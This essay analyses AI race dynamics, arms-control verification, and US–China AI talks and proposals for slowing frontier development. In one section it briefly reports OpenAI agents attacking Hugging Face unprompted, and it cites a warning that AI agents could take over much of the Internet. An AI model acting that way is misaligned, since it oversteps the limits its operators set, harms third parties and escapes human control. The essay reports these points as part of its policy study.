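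The history of the atomic bomb seems to offer little guidance on whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a global catastrophe. Manhattan Project scientists calculated that a test was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, so nobody had to make that choice.

This argument depends on progress being very sudden. Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that if AI improved more gradually, rivals could keep up or interfere before the leader's advantage became overwhelming. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that the same assumption makes racing a mistake.

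### Whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint

Katzke and Futerman give three reasons why a race would be dangerous. A rival that expected to lose might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. The sudden progress needed for a decisive advantage would make the AI hardest to control. And even if the AI obeyed its owners, the few people in charge of it could overpower their country's democratic institutions.

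They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone is worth 2, a race between both is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. With these values, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If they are right, even inspection that is far from perfect could give each country enough confidence to hold back.

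The weak point in Katzke and Futerman's argument is the value they give to racing alone. In the earlier illustration, suppose the leader signs a deal, cheats without being caught, and faces the same 0.2 risk of catastrophe as in an open race. It then gets the whole prize with probability 0.8, so cheating is worth 0.8. The largest share the follower would concede is 0.832, which is worth only 0.79 under the agreement. The leader is therefore tempted to cheat even on the best deal it could get. They reply that winning would bring further dangers, such as war and the loss of democracy, but this will not persuade a government that expects to manage those dangers.

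Restraint can break down between governments that both fear superintelligence. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligent system, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States holds back. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a lead can make the leading country more willing to pause. In their model, each country chooses either to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause and make its AI as safe as possible. If both pause, one country still eventually wins the whole prize, and the leader remains the most likely to win it.

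Their formulas give very different thresholds for pausing when one country has an 80% chance of winning, the winner gets everything, and there is little technical uncertainty. The leader would match its rival's pause if it thought a catastrophe would be at least 0.04 times as bad as winning would be good. The follower would match a pause only if it put that ratio at 3.1 or more. If the countries were level, the threshold would be 1.6 for both. In this example, a mutual pause is easier to sustain at parity because a lead of this size makes the follower much harder to persuade.

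Roussel and colleagues also describe a case where the leader is so far ahead that it would rather pause even if its rival kept racing. The follower may then use the pause to catch up. Their model is a one-off game between two countries, so it leaves out the possibility that the leader would notice and resume racing.

The worked example is consistent with this model. A leader objects to an agreement that gives away its advantage, while a follower objects to one that keeps it behind. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan because the plan would have kept it behind. The United States refused to give up MIRVs because it was ahead and wanted to protect its advantage.

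### What inspectors would learn

If cheating is tempting, the countries need some way to detect it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why agreements fail, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. The obstacle is that inspectors may also discover weak defences, targets for an attack or people willing to spy.

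Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection gave away no military advantage, some agreement would always be possible without perfect monitoring. When even the minimum inspection needed to deter cheating reveals too much, no agreement is possible.

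By 1996, five years after the Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its programmes to build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This obstruction made other governments more suspicious and contributed to the 2003 invasion. A weaker country can thus have good reason to resist inspection even when it is not breaking the rules, and a leading country that treats this resistance as proof of cheating may be wrong.

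Vaynman and Volpe explain why inspecting some technologies risks exposing more secrets than inspecting others. They classified 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors must look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they might see more unrelated secrets when a technology is widely used.

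| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range ballistic missiles: best prospects | Nuclear technology: possible with intrusive inspection |
| Many uses | Warships: possible with limited inspection or none | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors because intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about the host country's tanks or aircraft. But when a technology has many uses and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, verification requires inspectors, who could then learn about the host's other military capabilities. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone". Their classifications involve some judgement, but they cover so many technologies that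 their evidence is more convincing than a few famous treaties would be.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone. The difference between a civilian and a military system may lie in code that no government wants to show its rival, and the same AI may support many weapons and commercial products. They suggest regulating how governments use AI instead of which AI governments develop. Other countries could then respond only after the damage was done, which would be too late if Shulman and Armstrong are right about a decisive lead.

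Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, but make an exception for superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which would distinguish it from most civilian AI, and they point out that superintelligence could not be part of the economy before it existed. Countries could also keep these data centres separate from the computers that run military AI.

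This exception is plausible for enormous training runs but less so for the rest of the work. The companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell AI to businesses and armed forces, so inspectors might see valuable secrets unless the companies separated their operations. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

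### How long the leader has to respond

A lead can also make an agreement safer for the leader by giving it time to react to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which the follower is six months behind. If the leader paused while the follower kept going, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain to absorb as the gap closes.

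That margin shrinks during a pause, even if both countries comply. Gan assumes their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that starts cheating later can move faster. The time needed to catch up falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months even at the start of the pause.

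In Gan's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1. Cheating is worth 3.2 if it meets no effective response, but only 1 if the cheater is caught in time. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1), or about 32%. At that threshold, cheating would still succeed about 68% of the time, so a leader would have little comfort if a rival cheated anyway.

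As the time to respond gets shorter, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of detection, which costs more. By month 18.9, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last until month 31.8, but if it were twice as expensive, the countries would not sign. Gan chose these values to illustrate the argument, so the dates are not forecasts. More generally, an inspection schedule that is adequate when governments sign may become too slow while both are keeping their promises.

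The result also depends on what counts as winning. Gan assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader, even temporarily. But in the same example, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still reach the final level of AI first after restarting. If only finishing first matters, the follower would have no reason to cheat. On the other hand, Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the risk that it exposes secrets. Counting that risk would shorten the time an agreement could last.

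## The US lead and an AI agreement with China, 2023 to 2026

American companies are roughly half a year ahead of Chinese ones in frontier AI, and the two governments have begun to discuss its dangers. They have agreed on a few principles and on a way to warn each other about accidents, but not on any limit to what either may develop. Americans disagree over whether to extend the lead, use it to bargain, or give up some of it to gain time to make AI safer.

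### How large the lead is

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests of AI models into one index, then measures how long Chinese models took to match each level an American model had reached. From 2023 to the start of 2026, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. The average is close to the six months that researchers in both countries usually estimate.

These figures compare only released models, so they probably understate the US lead. A comparison of public models in spring 2026, for example, would have left out Anthropic's Mythos. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so outsiders can test them soon after they are finished.

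Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, makes the gap harder to interpret. By May 2026 the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A developer that trains on an American model's outputs can match that model's test scores without being able to invent the next method. To the extent that Chinese companies depend on distillation, the gap reflects both their own ability and their access to American models, and it would widen if they lost that access.

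The American advantage in computing power is much larger than the difference in test scores. It lets American companies run more experiments and serve more customers, which could lengthen their lead. A six-month lead also represents a greater difference in ability than it did in 2023 if AI is now improving faster. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

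Six or seven months is a fair estimate of the US lead over China in public models, but it does not directly measure military or economic strength and is weak evidence of how much power the United States has over China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would become military domination, and why it should matter more than manufacturing, energy or engineering talent.

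### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement by 28 countries and the European Union that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed over the next year and a half.

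Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and finds that Washington emphasized deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine. Both governments used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it.

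The first session of the dialogue took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed on an "incident line" for reporting AI accidents. Bessent also wanted the two governments to agree on what the leading dangers were, such as uncontrollable agents or non-state hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

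Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at their Washington summit later that month. A White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, so the name does not limit the talks to machines that surpass humans. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

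On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later, they agreed that it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails". Trump told NBC that they "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

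| Date | What the leaders agreed | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | One military use of AI, without inspection |
| May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Nothing |
| September 2026 | A channel for reporting AI incidents | Nothing |
| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | Nothing until the governments define them |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions that use AI | Possibly some military uses, once the governments define "major" |

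No entry in the table is a treaty, and none provides for checking that the other country complies. The nuclear statement comes closest to a rule because it identifies one decision that AI must not make. It was also easy to agree to, since neither government had said it wanted AI to launch its missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similarly easy concession in 1967, when they agreed not to put weapons on the Moon.

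The incident channel would commit the governments to act, but its terms are vague. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

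Talks with China can be useful to the United States even if they produce no limits on AI. Former American officials interviewed by Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* say the talks offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The Chinese government presumably knows this too, so it has a reason to reveal little.

### What Chinese officials and scholars say

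In public, Chinese officials present AI as a shared problem. Guo said the two countries should work together on AI development and governance. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that they should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

China also insists that every country has an equal right to develop AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asserts that right and opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. The proposal suggests that China does not want to stay outside international rules until it catches up, though China would also gain influence by hosting the organisation.

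Scholars at leading Chinese universities have been cautiously hopeful. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the news agency AFP after the May summit that the new talks might cover more than those of 2024, including AI's effect on youth employment. He thought that discussing advanced chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) describes the long-term prospects for cooperation as "promising" and the summit as having created a more pragmatic framework for discussing AI. Chinese academics rarely contradict their leaders on relations with the United States, so these views are better evidence of what Beijing is willing to discuss than of what agreement it would sign.

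The Chinese tone is much harsher when Americans propose limits and export controls together. After Amodei's September essay, the Global Times wrote that his plan aimed to hold back China's AI development and "exclude China from the global AI governance system" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The newspaper is not the government and Amodei is not an American official, so this was not a refusal of a formal offer, and Washington has not publicly made one.

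### Widening the lead before negotiating

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue for first extending the American lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks" and to increase American leverage in negotiations. A country could pause for months to fix a dangerous model if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two weeks ahead. The paper's recommendations also include preparing for an agreement by developing technology that countries can use to check each other's compliance even if they distrust each other.

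Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. If slowing it became necessary, they would have the government define in advance how much automation of AI research was too dangerous. Companies that crossed the threshold would have incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The lead would give the United States room to do this without China overtaking it.

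This position preserves the lead most easily because it requires no concessions at the start. But a bargaining advantage produces an agreement only if the leader eventually makes a concession, and leaders tend to delay that. After the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports. In Shenzhen, he said the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

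Cold War precedents are also discouraging. The United States tried to bargain from its atomic monopoly in 1946 and from its lead in MIRVs in 1973, but the Soviet Union refused both times and then caught up. China might be more willing to make concessions if it expected to fall further behind, but it is investing heavily in its own chips because it expects, or at least hopes, to narrow the gap.

Events in November 2026 provide limited evidence of how US pressure affects agreement with China. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still agreed to guardrails and to human involvement in military decisions. The pressure did not prevent this agreement, which required China to give up almost nothing, but there is no sign that it won any concession China would otherwise have refused.

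### Founding a joint body while ahead

Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested that the United States use its lead sooner, to build a global safety mechanism that might include China. A founding country has a strong influence on an organisation's membership, voting rules and technical standards, which are hard to change later. If the lead is going to shrink, the United States would do better to write the rules now than to wait. A body that began with testing methods and accident reports could also gain experience before anyone asked it to enforce limits.

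Intelsat, the satellite organisation, is the best precedent for this idea but also shows its main difficulty. Its members accepted American control only until they could renegotiate, and the Soviet Union, which would have had very few votes, never joined. China would probably also stay out of an AI body that allocated votes by computing power or model quality, and it has an alternative in the world organisation it has proposed.

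China is more likely to join a body in which it has an equal vote. The United States would then give up control of the rules but not its technological lead, as long as the body dealt only with accidents and tests. This would still carry some risk, because a detailed method for finding dangerous abilities in a model may also help someone build them. OpenAI, Lehane's company, also has an interest in the outcome, since rules written while it is near the front of the field are likely to suit it.

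### Spending part of the lead on a slowdown

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more detailed proposal in his September essay. He worried about the faster progress and about the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He thought a more capable group of agents might be able to take over much of the Internet within six to 12 months.

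Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels for this third step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

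Amodei argues that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI might go wrong. He thinks researchers can learn this from current models, so an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run three of Anthropic's main competitors, supported him within days. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

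A year or two is longer than most estimates of the American lead. Suppose the lead is seven months and American developers drop to half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The Chinese catch up after 14 months, in which the Americans have made seven months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has delayed the Americans by seven months. A milder slowdown makes the lead last longer but produces the same total delay, because the United States can give up only the seven months it has.

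The delay is longer if Chinese progress depends on American progress. If Chinese developers also slowed to three-quarters of their normal speed, they would take 28 months to catch up, and the delay would be 14 months. For a delay of a full year, the Chinese pace would have to fall by about a fifth. Such a slowdown could happen without any agreement, since Chinese developers would have fewer new American models and ideas to learn from.

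According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he also wants to slow China through tighter chip controls and stronger measures against distillation and model theft. In his second essay, published on 30 November, he argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with this argument but considers Anthropic's safety efforts far from adequate.

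The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States could do both if export controls slowed China more than American companies slowed themselves. But controls that strict would make China less willing to join the third step, as the Global Times' reaction suggests. Without China's cooperation, the United States can keep its lead during a slowdown only by holding China back, or by slowing so little that it gains little time.

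The second essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay somewhat weakens Anthropic's position against OpenAI and Google, but it does not reduce the American lead unless those companies wait too. Proposed federal laws would spread the burden among the companies. Amodei suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Even if each wait delayed progress by its full length, the lead would be long enough for two or three waits.

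Whether China would join an agreement would depend on which limit the United States proposed. China would give up little by accepting a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, because it already belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention. A shared limit on the pace of AI development would be much harder for China to accept, since it would keep China about as far behind the United States as it is now.

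### Whether China would use a treaty to catch up

Opponents of an agreement expect China to use one to catch up, which it could do without breaking the terms. If a treaty capped how capable AI could become, American companies would reach the cap first and stop, and Chinese companies would catch up a few months later. Limiting how fast both countries' AI could improve would preserve the American lead, but that would give China a reason to refuse. A cap might still be in the United States' interest if it considered AI above that level more dangerous than China having equally capable AI below it.

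Cheating is a more serious danger, as the secret Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Amodei cites the missile agreement of 1972 as a model for limiting how fast AI improves itself. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The comparison is weaker still because the 1972 agreement left out MIRVs (missiles carrying several warheads that can each hit a different target), and so did not restrict the kind of progress that Amodei wants to slow.

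China's chip shortage would make secret work on frontier AI harder, because a large project would take computers away from other uses. But inspectors would first need to know how many chips China had, and estimates of the smuggled ones alone vary so widely that inspectors could miss enough chips for a very large project.

This is a strong argument against relying on China's word or giving up the whole lead in one step. It is weaker against an agreement that includes inspections or that a country could leave quickly. It also applies to the United States, which has more computing power to cheat with and stronger companies that would profit from cheating, so Chinese negotiators would want the same assurances.

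### Whether the race itself prevents agreement

Other critics think that a race for dominance makes any serious agreement impossible. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent has said that nothing else would matter if China led. If officials believe this, they will see losing the race as the worst possible outcome for their country, and even a small risk that the rival will cheat will be reason enough not to sign. The New Indian Express applies the model by Roussel and colleagues to these remarks and finds that they imply the largest possible advantage for the winner, the case in which agreement is hardest.

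Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and he wants democracies strong enough to deter an attack. But he objects to seeking an overwhelming advantage. He asks how China would react if the United States were about to get one, and suggests that trying to preserve the lead at all costs makes China more likely to take risks. He also questions the assumption that Americans would still control AI powerful enough to make every other kind of strength irrelevant.

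In the model by Roussel and colleagues, greater fear of a catastrophe dissuades a follower from exploiting the leader's pause, but having fewer chips does not. This suggests that diplomacy should put convincing China of the danger ahead of limiting its chips. The New Indian Express criticizes Amodei's essay for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about accidents with Beijing. A shared record of accidents would reduce the US lead only slightly, and it might persuade Chinese officials that the danger is real. It might also fail to persuade them, particularly if they suspected Americans of exaggerating the danger to keep China behind.

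Rival states can still reach agreements, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in 1972 while competing in almost everything else. But both expected an open race to leave them worse off. American officials do not talk about AI in that way, and Chinese plans for self-sufficiency suggest that Beijing does not see it that way either. Of all the positions, this one would require the least from China, since the treaty would not preserve any country's advantage. It would also require American leaders to stop pursuing the advantage that most of them consider essential.

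### How a leader could show restraint

China would have to believe that an American slowdown was real before matching it. A promise would not be enough, because the United States might continue in secret or resume once China had stopped. Amodei considers outside evaluators the key to verification. They could work inside a company with the same access as employees, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks, and check whether it was training its models as it claimed.

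Such evaluators could reassure American companies about one another more easily than they could reassure China, because China would have to trust people who were probably American and worked with the permission of American companies. Sending Chinese inspectors instead would expose the secrets the United States most wants to protect. Even trustworthy evaluators inside every company could not rule out a secret government project elsewhere.

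If the United States promised to train its models to respect other countries' sovereignty, as *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests, Chinese officials would need a way to confirm that it had. Hardware is easier to check. A government could let outsiders count the chips in its largest data centres, or install devices that record how those chips are used. These measures would expose less about a model than reading its code would, but they would miss improvements that needed little computing power. Fist and colleagues want the government to speed up work on such tools now, while the results could still affect what negotiators can offer.

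A sacrifice can be more convincing than a statement, provided the rival can see it. Anthropic's delay is a sacrifice, but Chinese officials have only the company's word for it. Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons was real and public, but the Soviet Union then expanded its own programme. Visible restraint can make an agreement easier to reach, but a leading country that depends on its rival to reciprocate also needs a way to check whether it has.
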